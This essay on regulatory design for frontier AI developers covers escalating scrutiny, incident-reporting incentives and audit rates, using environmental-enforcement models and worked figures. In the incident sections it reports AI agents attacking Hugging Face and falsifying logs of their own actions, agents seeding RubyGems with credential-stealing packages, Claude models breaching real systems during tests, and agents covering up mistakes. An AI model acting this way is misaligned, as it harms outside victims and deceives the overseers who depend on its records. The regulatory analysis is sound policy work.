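Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, imagined an agency that divides firms into a lightly inspected group and a target group that it inspects more often. When the agency catches a firm in the first group violating, it moves the firm to the target group. The firm can leave only after an inspection finds it complying. The extra compliance that results is called enforcement leverage. Supervisors of nuclear reactors and banks use similar tiers.

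The model needs a few symbols:

- c is what it costs the firm to comply for one period.
- F is the fine for each violation the agency finds.
- p₁ and p₂ are the chances of an inspection in any period, in the light group and the target group. p₂ is larger.
- u is the chance that the agency releases a targeted firm after an inspection finds it complying.
- β is the discount factor, the weight a firm gives today to a dollar of cost next period. It lies between 0 and 1.
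- E₁ and E₂ are the total discounted costs a firm expects from now on, starting in the light group or the target group.

Inspections always reveal whether the firm complied. Consider a firm that violates while it is in the light group and complies while it is in the target group. Its costs are

E₁ = p₁F + β[(1 − p₁)E₁ + p₁E₂]

E₂ = c + β[p₂uE₁ + (1 − p₂u)E₂].

In the light group, the firm risks a fine now and moves to the target group next period with probability p₁. In the target group, it pays the cost of complying now and returns to the light group next period with probability p₂u.

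Suppose the targeted firm considers violating for one period. It would save c but expect to pay p₂F, and it would certainly stay in the target group. So it complies only if

c + β[p₂uE₁ + (1 − p₂u)E₂] ≤ p₂F + βE₂,

which simplifies to

c ≤ p₂F + βp₂u(E₂ − E₁).

The expected fine, p₂F, is the only incentive in the one-period model. Leverage adds βp₂u(E₂ − E₁), the discounted value of a chance to return to lighter treatment.

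Subtracting one cost equation from the other gives the saving from release:

E₂ − E₁ = (c − p₁F)/(1 − β + βp₁ + βp₂u).

Putting this into the condition and solving for c gives the highest cost at which a targeted firm will comply:

c* = p₂F + βp₂u(p₂ − p₁)F/(1 − β + βp₁).

*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) derives a more general version of this threshold. A firm always complies if its compliance cost is at most p₁F, never complies if that cost is above c*, and otherwise complies only while it is in the target group.

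### A worked example

Let the agency inspect 10% of light-group firms and 50% of targeted firms each period. Set F = 1, so that all costs are multiples of the maximum fine, and let β = 0.9 and u = 1, which means that one clean inspection always gets a firm out. Then

c* = 0.5 + (0.45 × 0.4)/0.19 ≈ 1.45.

Without leverage, inspecting half of all firms would persuade a firm to comply only if compliance cost no more than 0.5. Even if the agency inspected every firm in every period, the fine alone would persuade a firm to comply only if compliance cost no more than 1.

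A firm with a compliance cost of 1.4 expects to lose about 2.83 from now on if it is in the light group and 4.86 if it is in the target group, a difference of 2.03. Complying in the target group saves it an expected fine of 0.5 and gives it a chance of release to the light group worth 0.45 × 2.03, or 0.91. These benefits total 1.41, just enough to justify spending 1.4 on compliance.

Once released, though, the firm goes back to violating. On average, it spends ten periods in the light group before an inspector catches it, then two in the target group before a clean inspection. So it complies only one-sixth of the time.

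The agency can get more compliance by releasing firms from the targeted group more slowly or by inspecting firms outside that group more often, but either change reduces the maximum amount a targeted firm will spend on compliance.

| Chance of release after a clean inspection | Inspection rate in the light group | Highest cost at which a targeted firm complies | Share of time it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
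| 100% | 10% | 1.45 | 17% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.97 | 29% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 100% | 30% | 0.74 | 38% |

An agency gains leverage by forgiving violations in the light group. If it imposed no fines there and kept F = 1 in the target group, the threshold in the first row would rise from 1.45 to 1.68, because release from the target group would be worth more. This may be why agencies that seemed lenient still obtained some compliance.

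The maximum fines in New York and Illinois follow a similar pattern, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At the inspection rates above, a targeted developer would comply if doing so cost up to about $4.8 million per period, assuming a clean inspection restored the lower maximum. The expected fine alone would justify spending only $1.5 million. This is a useful gain, but far short of the $20 million at stake in the running example.

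### Adding procedures to the target group

Closer scrutiny usually involves more than extra inspections. Suppose that a targeted firm must also go through procedures that cost it m per period, whether or not it complies, such as additional interviews or a longer review. The threshold c* then rises by

βp₂um/(1 − β + βp₁),

which is 2.37m in the example. The effect is larger than m because a firm that keeps violating stays in the target group and pays m again and again.

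Each model release counts as one period here. With a $1 million fine, the developer in the running example would carry out its risk assessment while in the target group if the procedures cost about $7.8 million per release.

These procedures can also deter the first violation. In Harrington's version, as Friesen points out, a move to the target group is no threat to a firm that always complies, since it would pay the same c in either group. Once the target group involves a cost that compliant firms also bear, every firm has a reason to stay out. A firm in the light group will then comply if

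c ≤ p₁[F + βm/(1 − β + βp₂u)].

The second term in the brackets is the expected procedural cost of a stay in the target group. The formula is therefore the earlier deterrence condition, p × (F + C) ≥ g, with the procedural cost C spread over several periods.

Deterring the first violation is much more expensive than getting a targeted developer to comply. The procedures would have to cost about $122 million per release if the chance of inspection in the light group were 10%, or about $24 million if it were 50%.

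At $7.8 million, the developer keeps violating until an inspector catches it, and then bears the procedural cost each time it enters the target group. A regulator that relies on a moderate m will therefore actually have to impose the procedures, which makes it more important that the procedures produce information or safety.

### What escalation achieved in US air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts have enforced air pollution rules in roughly this way. They designate plants with serious or repeated violations as "high priority violators". In 2011, for example, workers at a Texas oil refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open, causing a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and regulators designated the plant a high priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The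 plant returned to ordinary treatment in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated this system's effects in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, using data on 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. An earlier working paper (Blundell et al., 2018) describes the data in detail.

| Each quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
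|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine, including plants that paid nothing | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Chance that the plant invests in pollution control | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

Plants with worse problems may both attract inspectors and need more repairs, so these averages don't show that scrutiny causes investment. The economists therefore built a model in which a violating plant decides each quarter whether to invest, knowing how regulators treat plants with its record. They estimated the costs of investment, fines, inspections and priority status that best explained plants' actual decisions, allowing those costs to differ among plants. They then simulated other enforcement policies.

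In the main simulation, regulators fined regular and high priority violators at the same rate, and priority status carried no burden of its own. Blundell and colleagues found that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its original level, regulators would have to collect 519% more in fines. Steeper escalation would achieve little, since doubling the fines on high priority violators reduced damage by less than 3% in the working paper's simulations.

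The study can't show a regulator with capped fines how much of this came from scrutiny and how much from larger fines, because the simulation removed the escalating fines and the cost of priority status together. The simulation also left the inspection rates for each status unchanged, so it doesn't measure the effect of the extra inspections.

Some evidence suggests that priority status itself matters to plants. In a version of their model that gives all plants the same costs, Blundell and colleagues estimated that a quarter in priority status was as costly to a plant as a $10,900 fine, not counting the inspections and fines that came with it. That is more than the average fine such a plant paid. When they let costs vary between plants, the estimate for the largest group, 44% of the total, was $5,600. The status may hurt a plant's reputation or its relations with neighbors, so the list might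 have less effect if an agency kept it secret.

Other field studies found smaller or narrower effects. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes a study of American pulp and paper mills in which inspectors visited more often for one or two quarters after finding a violation. Another study, of petroleum storage sites in Canada, found that inspections deterred later violations only slightly.

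### Laboratory tests

Field data don't show what firms do when inspectors are absent. To observe every choice, Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University play the role of the firm in a game. Each student made 61 decisions about whether to comply or violate, across seven versions of the game, and earned real money, with median earnings of $12.75.

The computer inspected students in the light group 20% of the time and fined violators 50 experimental dollars. In the target group it inspected 50% of the time and fined violators 300, so the expected fine was 150. The cost of complying was 7, 100, 200 or 375. If the computer inspected a student in the target group and found them complying, the student had either a 10% or a 90% chance of release. After every period, there was a 90% chance that the same version would continue, which corresponds to β = 0.9.

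The table shows how often students violated in the target group, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| Cost of complying | 10% chance of release | 90% chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Not tested | 15% (0%) |
| 100 | 22% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| 200 | 49% (100%) | 37% (0%) |
| 375 | 81% (100%) | 64% (100%) |

The sharpest test of leverage is a cost of 200, which is more than the expected fine of 150. Under the model, students should always violate when the chance of release is 10% and never violate when it is 90%, but the violation rate fell by only 12 percentage points between the two. Students did somewhat better with practice. In the last three versions they played, the rate was 47% at a 10% chance of release and 29% at a 90% chance.

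However, a better chance of release also reduced violations when the cost was 375, where the model predicted no effect. Cason and Gangadharan explained both results by assuming that people usually choose the more profitable option and make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. Their estimates did not support the alternative explanation that students complied because they disliked risk.

In the light group, students with a cost of 200 and a good chance of release violated 89% of the time. This fits the part of Harrington's prediction that says firms go back to violating once the agency relaxes. An earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues produced similar behavior, with 12% compliance in the light group and 75% in the target group.

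A frontier developer with lawyers and financial analysts would probably calculate more carefully than students in a 45-minute session. Still, an agency shouldn't design a scheme in which the developer only barely prefers to comply, like the firm above with a cost of 1.4 and a benefit of 1.41, because a small error by either side would be enough to make the developer violate.

The quality of inspections may also matter more than their number. In *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance*, Baris, Gupta and Araral (2025) ran an inspection game with 164 people in India, Singapore and Kazakhstan, in which players could try to evade detection and inspections could differ in quality. They concluded that better inspections add more deterrence than more frequent inspections or larger fines when the agency has limited capacity and firms can game its methods. In one of the models Heyes surveys,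 frequent inspections encourage firms to make their operations harder to inspect, while thorough ones have the opposite effect. For AI, this favors an occasional close examination of a model and its test records over a monthly questionnaire.

### Objections to the model

Harrington assumed that all firms are alike and that the agency knows what compliance costs them. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration under asymmetric information* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's results don't necessarily hold without these assumptions.

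Targeting can lower overall compliance. Suppose that eight of ten firms have a compliance cost of 0.15 and the other two have a cost of 1.4. If the agency inspects every firm one-sixth of the time, the expected fine is about 0.167, so the eight low-cost firms always comply and overall compliance is 80%. If the agency instead uses the two groups from the worked example, it carries out the same number of inspections on average, but the expected fine in the light group is only 0.1. All ten firms therefore violate when they are in that group, and overall compliance drops to 17%. Targeting improves compliance among the two high-cost firms but reduces it among the eight low-cost ones.

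Differences among firms can also make escalation more valuable. When Blundell and colleagues assumed that all plants had the same costs, ending escalation raised pollution damage by about 21%. When they let costs differ, ending it more than doubled the damage. Under escalating penalties, plants that can fix a problem cheaply tend to do so early, while the rest wait until penalties are high, so the regulator doesn't need to know each plant's costs in advance. Given both results, an agency should keep enough scrutiny in the light group to keep firms that can comply cheaply in compliance, and use the target group for the others.

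Friesen questioned whether the agency should wait for a violation. If the purpose is to save inspections, the agency can move firms into the target group at random and never inspect the light group. In the worked example, if the agency moved 10% of light-group firms each period, a firm would still spend one-sixth of its time in the target group, but the agency would make half as many inspections. The threshold would be 1.68, the same as when the agency charges no fine in the light group.

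Random entry stops working when the agency wants high compliance, because firms would have to spend most of their time in the target group, yet they leave it after each clean inspection. With β = 0.9, a goal of 90% compliance is feasible only if compliance costs at most about 12% of the maximum fine. Random entry is also unfair, because the agency would impose closer scrutiny on firms that had done nothing to deserve it. And since entry wouldn't depend on a firm's conduct, it couldn't deter a first violation the way costly procedures can.

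Leniency may have a different explanation. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, argued that an agency may tolerate violations of some rules in return for compliance with others. Heyes gives an example with two rules, each of which costs a firm 15 to obey, and a maximum fine of 10 per violation. Even if the agency catches every violation, the firm would rather pay 20 in fines than 30 to comply. If the agency offers to ignore one violation in exchange for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts, because obeying one rule costs 15, which is less than the 20 it would pay in fines. Compliance rises from zero to one-half, and the agency collects no fines.

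The same offer does harm if compliance costs little. A firm that could obey each rule for 8 would have complied with both without the deal, so the deal halves its compliance. Records like Connecticut's fit both explanations, because each predicts few fines and partial compliance. An agency could also be using both methods at once. In a deal with an AI developer, an agency might accept late paperwork if the developer completes every test before release. This would make sense only if the agency was fairly sure that the developer would otherwise neither complete every test nor file on time.

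Either method requires the agency to control how leniently violations are treated. Heyes notes that lawsuits by private groups could reduce compliance by punishing violations that the agency chose to overlook. Frontier developers answer to several states and the European Union, any of which might sue over conduct that another has forgiven. Release from California's target group would be worth less to a developer that New York was still investigating for the same incident.

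### Leverage over a few AI developers

The threat of closer scrutiny after a violation lets an agency rely on fewer inspections, which matters most when it has thousands of plants to watch. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an agency could in principle inspect all of them closely. But thorough inspections of AI models need scarce experts, so the agency may still lack the capacity.

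An agency may run short of inspectors when several developers violate the rules at once. Suppose it can carry out one full inspection per quarter and oversees five developers. With one developer in the target group, the rates in the worked example require an average of 0.9 inspections per quarter, which is within the agency's capacity. With all five in the target group, they require 2.5, and the agency can inspect each developer in only 20% of quarters. If the developers expected that rate to last, the highest cost at which they would still comply would fall from 1.45 times the fine to about 0.3 times. Simultaneous violations are quite plausible, since OpenAI told California that every major laboratory has found the same problem.

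Liu (2008), in *Essays on Environmental Policies Under Incomplete Enforcement*, modeled an agency with a fixed number of inspections, so inspecting one firm more means inspecting another less. The agency compares the firms it has inspected and targets a limited number with the highest emissions. In simulations, this was generally better than spreading inspections at random. An AI regulator would find this scheme harder to copy because it has no measure as simple as tons of emissions for ranking developers.

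Automated monitoring might not solve the capacity problem either. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) found that a partial investment in AI monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence, especially when people must review each alert and there are too few reviewers. An agency that adds automated checks should therefore also hire reviewers, or set the checks to produce few false alarms.

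Leverage also depends on companies caring about the future. If the discount factor β is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the threshold in the worked example falls from 1.45 to 0.68, only slightly above the expected fine of 0.5. A developer might discount the future this heavily if it believed that the next few months would decide who leads the industry, or if it expected a federal law to displace the state regimes before closer scrutiny began.

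The most serious difficulty with Harrington's scheme is that firms with high compliance costs comply only after they have violated the rule. One-sixth compliance may be a real improvement for a factory that emits a little too much smoke each month, but it would be a terrible result for a rule against releasing a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, because the first violation may cause a catastrophe. Friesen shows that targeting offers no advantage over treating all firms alike if the agency needs full compliance.

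Costly procedures in the target group partly get around this result, as the figures of $122 million and $24 million per release showed. But they deter only a developer that knows it is taking the risk and expects to survive the violation and face the procedures afterward. They don't prevent honest misjudgments of what a model can do. For the gravest hazards, the agency needs to check the model before release rather than respond afterward.

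A regulator could keep a developer in the target group permanently after a serious violation. Greenberg proposed a permanent group for repeat offenders in a 1984 model of tax enforcement, and it can reduce violations dramatically. However, Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in that group. If an agency inspected a careful developer every quarter, with a 2% chance of a false finding each time, the developer would have a 55% chance of at least one false finding within ten years. Permanent scrutiny after a single finding would then stop distinguishing careful developers from careless ones, and neither would gain anything by improving.

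Leverage works better for lesser violations, such as a late report, a missing risk summary, or a test promised in the developer's framework but skipped. These can happen many times without causing any deaths, and an agency can detect some of them from documents. The agency could respond by examining the developer's next model more closely, including for the most dangerous capabilities. This would make a catastrophe less likely only if developers that neglect small duties also tend to neglect large ones. That seems plausible, but nobody has yet tested it for frontier AI, so the agency should also examine some models from developers with clean records.

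## Incident reports and the incentive to stay silent

An agency can respond only to violations it knows about. Many failures of frontier models happen on the developer's own computers, where officials can't see them, so the frontier AI laws require developers to report the most serious ones. But a report can lead to questions, reviews and lawsuits, which gives a developer a reason not to report.

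### What developers must report

In California, the duty begins with a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
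- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short, covering only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

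The Office of Emergency Services must review each report and may pass it to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. SB 53 doesn't provide for any further step. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published with the institute's proposals for California, points out that the law gives the office no authority to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. For now, most of the downside of reporting would come from elsewhere, such as a lawsuit by the Attorney General.

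New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), is similar but allows only 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
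| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office |

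European providers can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets firmer deadlines. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to property. An expert panel convened by California's governor recommended cutting the state's 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

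A shorter deadline helps if officials can act on early news, for example by warning other companies with the same weakness. But engineers may not understand a failure after two days, and neither state requires a developer to correct or complete its first report. A short notice within 48 hours, followed by a required full explanation some weeks later, would probably work better than either deadline alone.

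The periodic summaries of risk from internal use could reveal problems that never become reportable incidents. However, both states require a summary only of "any assessment" the developer makes, so a developer can limit what California learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. New York has slightly more control because its office must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

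### Incidents that the definitions may miss

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested these definitions. According to the Institute for Law & AI, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved, 700 of them took part in the attack, and some falsified the records of their own actions. But no deaths or injuries are known, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The incident could therefore fall only under California's deception category, which requires a difficult judgment about whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. California's reporting duty also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and public data don't show whether the main model in the attack exceeded that threshold.

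OpenAI did report the attack to the European AI Office, though it is also uncertain whether EU law required the report. EU legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems, before they added rules for general-purpose models. Of the four kinds of harm the definition covers, only "serious harm to property" plausibly fits, and lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines extend the reporting duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts.

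The AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market. The main model in the attack was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public during the incident, which gave the AI Office a stronger claim to a report. An attack that involved only internal models might not be reportable.

OpenAI left at least one other incident unreported. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain OpenAI's silence. The Commission couldn't impose fines until August, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI reported its agents'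 attack on Hugging Face and not the RubyGems incident, since both happened before then.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9, 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to conceal their actions.

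These disclosures show that developers sometimes report failures when the law may not require it. In most of these cases, though, an outside victim could have noticed the attack and made it public anyway. OpenAI set a stronger example of candor in September, when it published six reports on misbehaving models, including agents that covered up mistakes, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Outsiders still can't tell how many similar failures any company has left unreported.

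California's lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's own admissions, which may make developers more cautious about such candor. The state has good reason to use that evidence, but a rival with a similar record may decide to keep quiet.

### When silence is cheaper

Let R be the cost that follows a report, D the cost if the regulator discovers that the developer concealed an incident, and q the chance of discovery. A developer that cares only about money reports if

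R ≤ q × D.

Suppose reporting an incident leads to $2 million in follow-up costs for staff time, outside experts and delay, while concealing it costs $5 million if discovered. If the chance of discovery is 30%, silence costs $1.5 million on average, so the developer says nothing. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 40%.

The $5 million is a high estimate, because California can fine a developer at most $1 million for failing to report. If the only other consequence were the same $2 million of follow-up, discovered concealment would cost $3 million, and the developer would report only if the chance of discovery were at least 67%.

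A European fine could be much larger. At the $168 million cap implied by Anthropic's 2025 revenue rate, about a 1% chance of discovery would be enough to deter silence. But an unclear definition weakens that threat. If the provider thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the Commission would treat its silence as a violation and impose the full fine, the required chance of discovery rises to 12%.

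*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains how a state can get violators to confess without weakening deterrence. If the fine is $1 million and the state catches 30% of violators, a violator who stays silent expects to pay $300,000. If the state offers a fine of just under $300,000 to anyone who confesses, violators will prefer to confess. Their expected fine barely changes, so the rule still deters about as many people. The state saves the cost of investigating those who confess, though it must still be ready to investigate everyone else.

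For the developer, the corresponding figure is $1.5 million. Cutting the follow-up cost from $2 million to just under $1.5 million barely weakens deterrence, because a developer that stays silent expects to lose no more than that anyway. The agency also gets a report it wouldn't otherwise have received.

### Making reports cheaper than silence

The regulator can change any of the three quantities:

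| Change | Cost after a report | Cost of discovered concealment | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $5 million | 30% | $1.5 million | Silence |
| Lighter follow-up | $1.4 million | $5 million | 30% | $1.5 million | Report |
| Heavier treatment of concealment | $2 million | $7 million | 30% | $2.1 million | Report |
| Better detection | $2 million | $5 million | 45% | $2.25 million | Report |
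| A little of each | $1.8 million | $5.5 million | 35% | $1.93 million | Report |

Lighter follow-up is the easiest change for an agency to make, but the agency can cut too much. If the follow-up cost fell to $1 million, the developer would still report, but an incident would cost it $1 million instead of $1.5 million. Spending $1.2 million on a precaution that was certain to prevent the incident would no longer save the developer money. The agency should therefore first remove the parts of its follow-up that only add burden, such as repeated interviews and duplicate forms, and keep the investigation into what went wrong.

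The Institute for Law & AI suggests a mild form of leniency for Europe. The AI Office could announce that it will treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. The Code of Practice already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but SB 53 has no such provision.

A regulator with capped fines can use its procedures to penalize concealment. It can move a developer that hid an incident into the target group, where closer reviews of its next models might cost several million dollars. This is a good use of expensive scrutiny, because one concealed incident is a reason to look for others.

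Heavy penalties for silence can discourage a developer that has missed the deadline from reporting at all. If a late report adds a $1 million fine to the $2 million of follow-up, reporting costs $3 million, and the developer will report only if the chance of discovery is at least 60%. A fine that starts small and rises with the length of the delay would preserve the incentive to report. SB 53 allows this because its fines vary with severity.

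A developer may also avoid learning about incidents. Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of finding an incident that the developer never noticed, and the developer then bears only the ordinary $2 million of follow-up. Ignorance would cost it $600,000 on average, less than reporting would cost even with the lighter follow-up, so the developer has a financial reason not to monitor its models closely. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. If breaching that duty cost as much as concealment, ignorance would cost $1.5 million on average, slightly more than the $1.4 million cost of a report. The margin is small, and monitoring also costs money, so the agency would probably have to check the monitoring directly.

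The institute's most important proposal is to define incidents by observable events. A developer would have to report whenever a model gets around its controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is hurt. Company lawyers would have less room to decide that an incident doesn't count. The duty would also apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including smaller ones and those still in training.

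A broader duty would produce many more reports. If each of the 80 losses of control in California's complaint were reportable and led to follow-up costing $2 million, OpenAI would face $160 million in costs and have a strong reason to interpret the definition narrowly. The agency would need to close most reports after a brief review and save full investigations for the few that reveal a new danger.

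### Evidence from environmental self-disclosure

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried this kind of leniency since the 1990s. Under its Audit Policy, the agency waives most or all of the punitive part of a fine if a company finds its own violation, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule.

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if the facilities had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This fits the inequality above, in which a higher chance of discovery and milder consequences for reporting both favor disclosure.

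Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators later shifted their attention away from facilities that had disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. Those facilities then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the reduced scrutiny seems to have been justified. However, companies chose whether to take part, and those that already planned to improve may have been the most willing to disclose.

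*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned missing reports than emissions. An AI regulator could likewise receive a steady supply of reports about late documents and trivial malfunctions while developers keep quiet about the failures that would hurt them most. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of whether a reporting system works.

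### Employees as a source of detection

An incident with no outside victim may be known only to the developer's staff. Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering an incident, and each employee who knows about it has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities. Three employees raise the chance of discovery to 40%, the point at which the developer does better by reporting in the original example. Ten would raise it to 58%. Colleagues influence one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but even a few people who feel safe to speak can change whether reporting is in the developer's interest.

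SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

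"Covered employee" includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees an agent escape its test environment may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). California's expert panel has recommended extending the protections to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

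Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* criticizes California's threshold for catastrophic risk as too high to protect many people with important information. The narrow definition of an incident makes this worse. If the law doesn't require a developer to report an event like the one at RubyGems, the developer commits no violation by staying silent, and an employee who reveals the event is protected only if they have reason to believe it shows a catastrophic danger. A broader definition would therefore protect more disclosures as well as require more reports.

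### Checking whether reports are true

A developer can also file a report on time but leave out the most serious facts. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (Jaag, 2026) calculates how often a regulator must audit reports to keep the senders honest. The paper is general economic theory about a regulator that asks producers for private information so it can direct a public service, but the calculation applies to any report that affects how the regulator treats the sender.

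Let G be what the sender gains from a false report that nobody checks, F the largest fine the regulator can collect, and a the chance of an audit. An audit always exposes a false report, cancels its benefit and leads to the fine. Lying therefore brings an expected gain of (1 − a)G − aF. The lie stops paying when

a ≥ G/(F + G).

Jaag also requires honesty to be more profitable than lying by some safety margin, which slightly raises the required chance of an audit. The table omits this margin and shows the lowest chance of an audit at which lying becomes unprofitable.

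| Gain from a false report | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $3 million | Fine of $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| $4 million | 80% | 57% | 12% |
| $20 million | 95% | 87% | 40% |

Suppose an honest summary of internal risks would lead to a review that costs the developer $4 million. With California's maximum fine, the state would have to audit at least 80% of such summaries to deter developers from lying. Auditing nearly every summary may be feasible because there are so few frontier developers. But the 80% figure is only correct if audits catch every false summary they examine. If they caught only half, even auditing every summary would not deter a developer from lying to avoid the review.

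The regulator must also be able to take away what a developer gains by lying. If a false summary lets a developer release a model two weeks early and the audit takes place a month later, the developer keeps its profits and loses only the expected fine. That fine is too small to deter lying whenever the gain exceeds the cap, so when a report affects a release, the audit has to come before the release.

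Jaag points out that the regulator must commit to its audits in advance. Once it expects every report to be honest, audits look like a waste of money, and a regulator with a tight budget will be tempted to stop them. Developers that foresee this will start to lie. A legislature can reduce the temptation by writing the audit rate into law and funding the audits separately.

Costly audits can also justify stricter rules. In Jaag's model, the gain from lying grows with the activity that the regulator permits, so more activity requires more auditing. The regulator should therefore restrict the activity more than it would if it could learn the truth at a fixed cost. If wider internal use of an AI model gives a developer more to gain from lying, an agency with few auditors would have a reason to set tighter limits on that use.

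## Safety reviews and outside audits

Jaag's calculation assumed an auditor who always exposes a false report. A real auditor has to know where to look, get access to the evidence, and be willing to deliver bad news to a company that may have hired it. Even an imperfect review can affect a developer more than a capped fine does, because the developer has to prepare for it and may have to wait for the result.

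### How a review changes what a developer does

A review can find a fault that the developer missed. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to change the public version as a result (METR, 2026).

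The developer may also find faults while it prepares the evidence. Claude models broke into outside systems in four incidents, and Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January. Staff found them in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Staff discovered the fourth incident by collecting the evidence, not through METR's analysis of it, so a review can be useful even if the reviewer is not especially skilled.

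A review can also delay a release. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefense. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei was answering a critic and had a reason to emphasize the sacrifice, but a lead of several months is worth a great deal to a frontier developer.

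### What a delay costs

If a new model adds $20 million of revenue a day, a 14-day hold on its release costs the developer $280 million. That is 93 times the largest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois and 280 times the largest in California.

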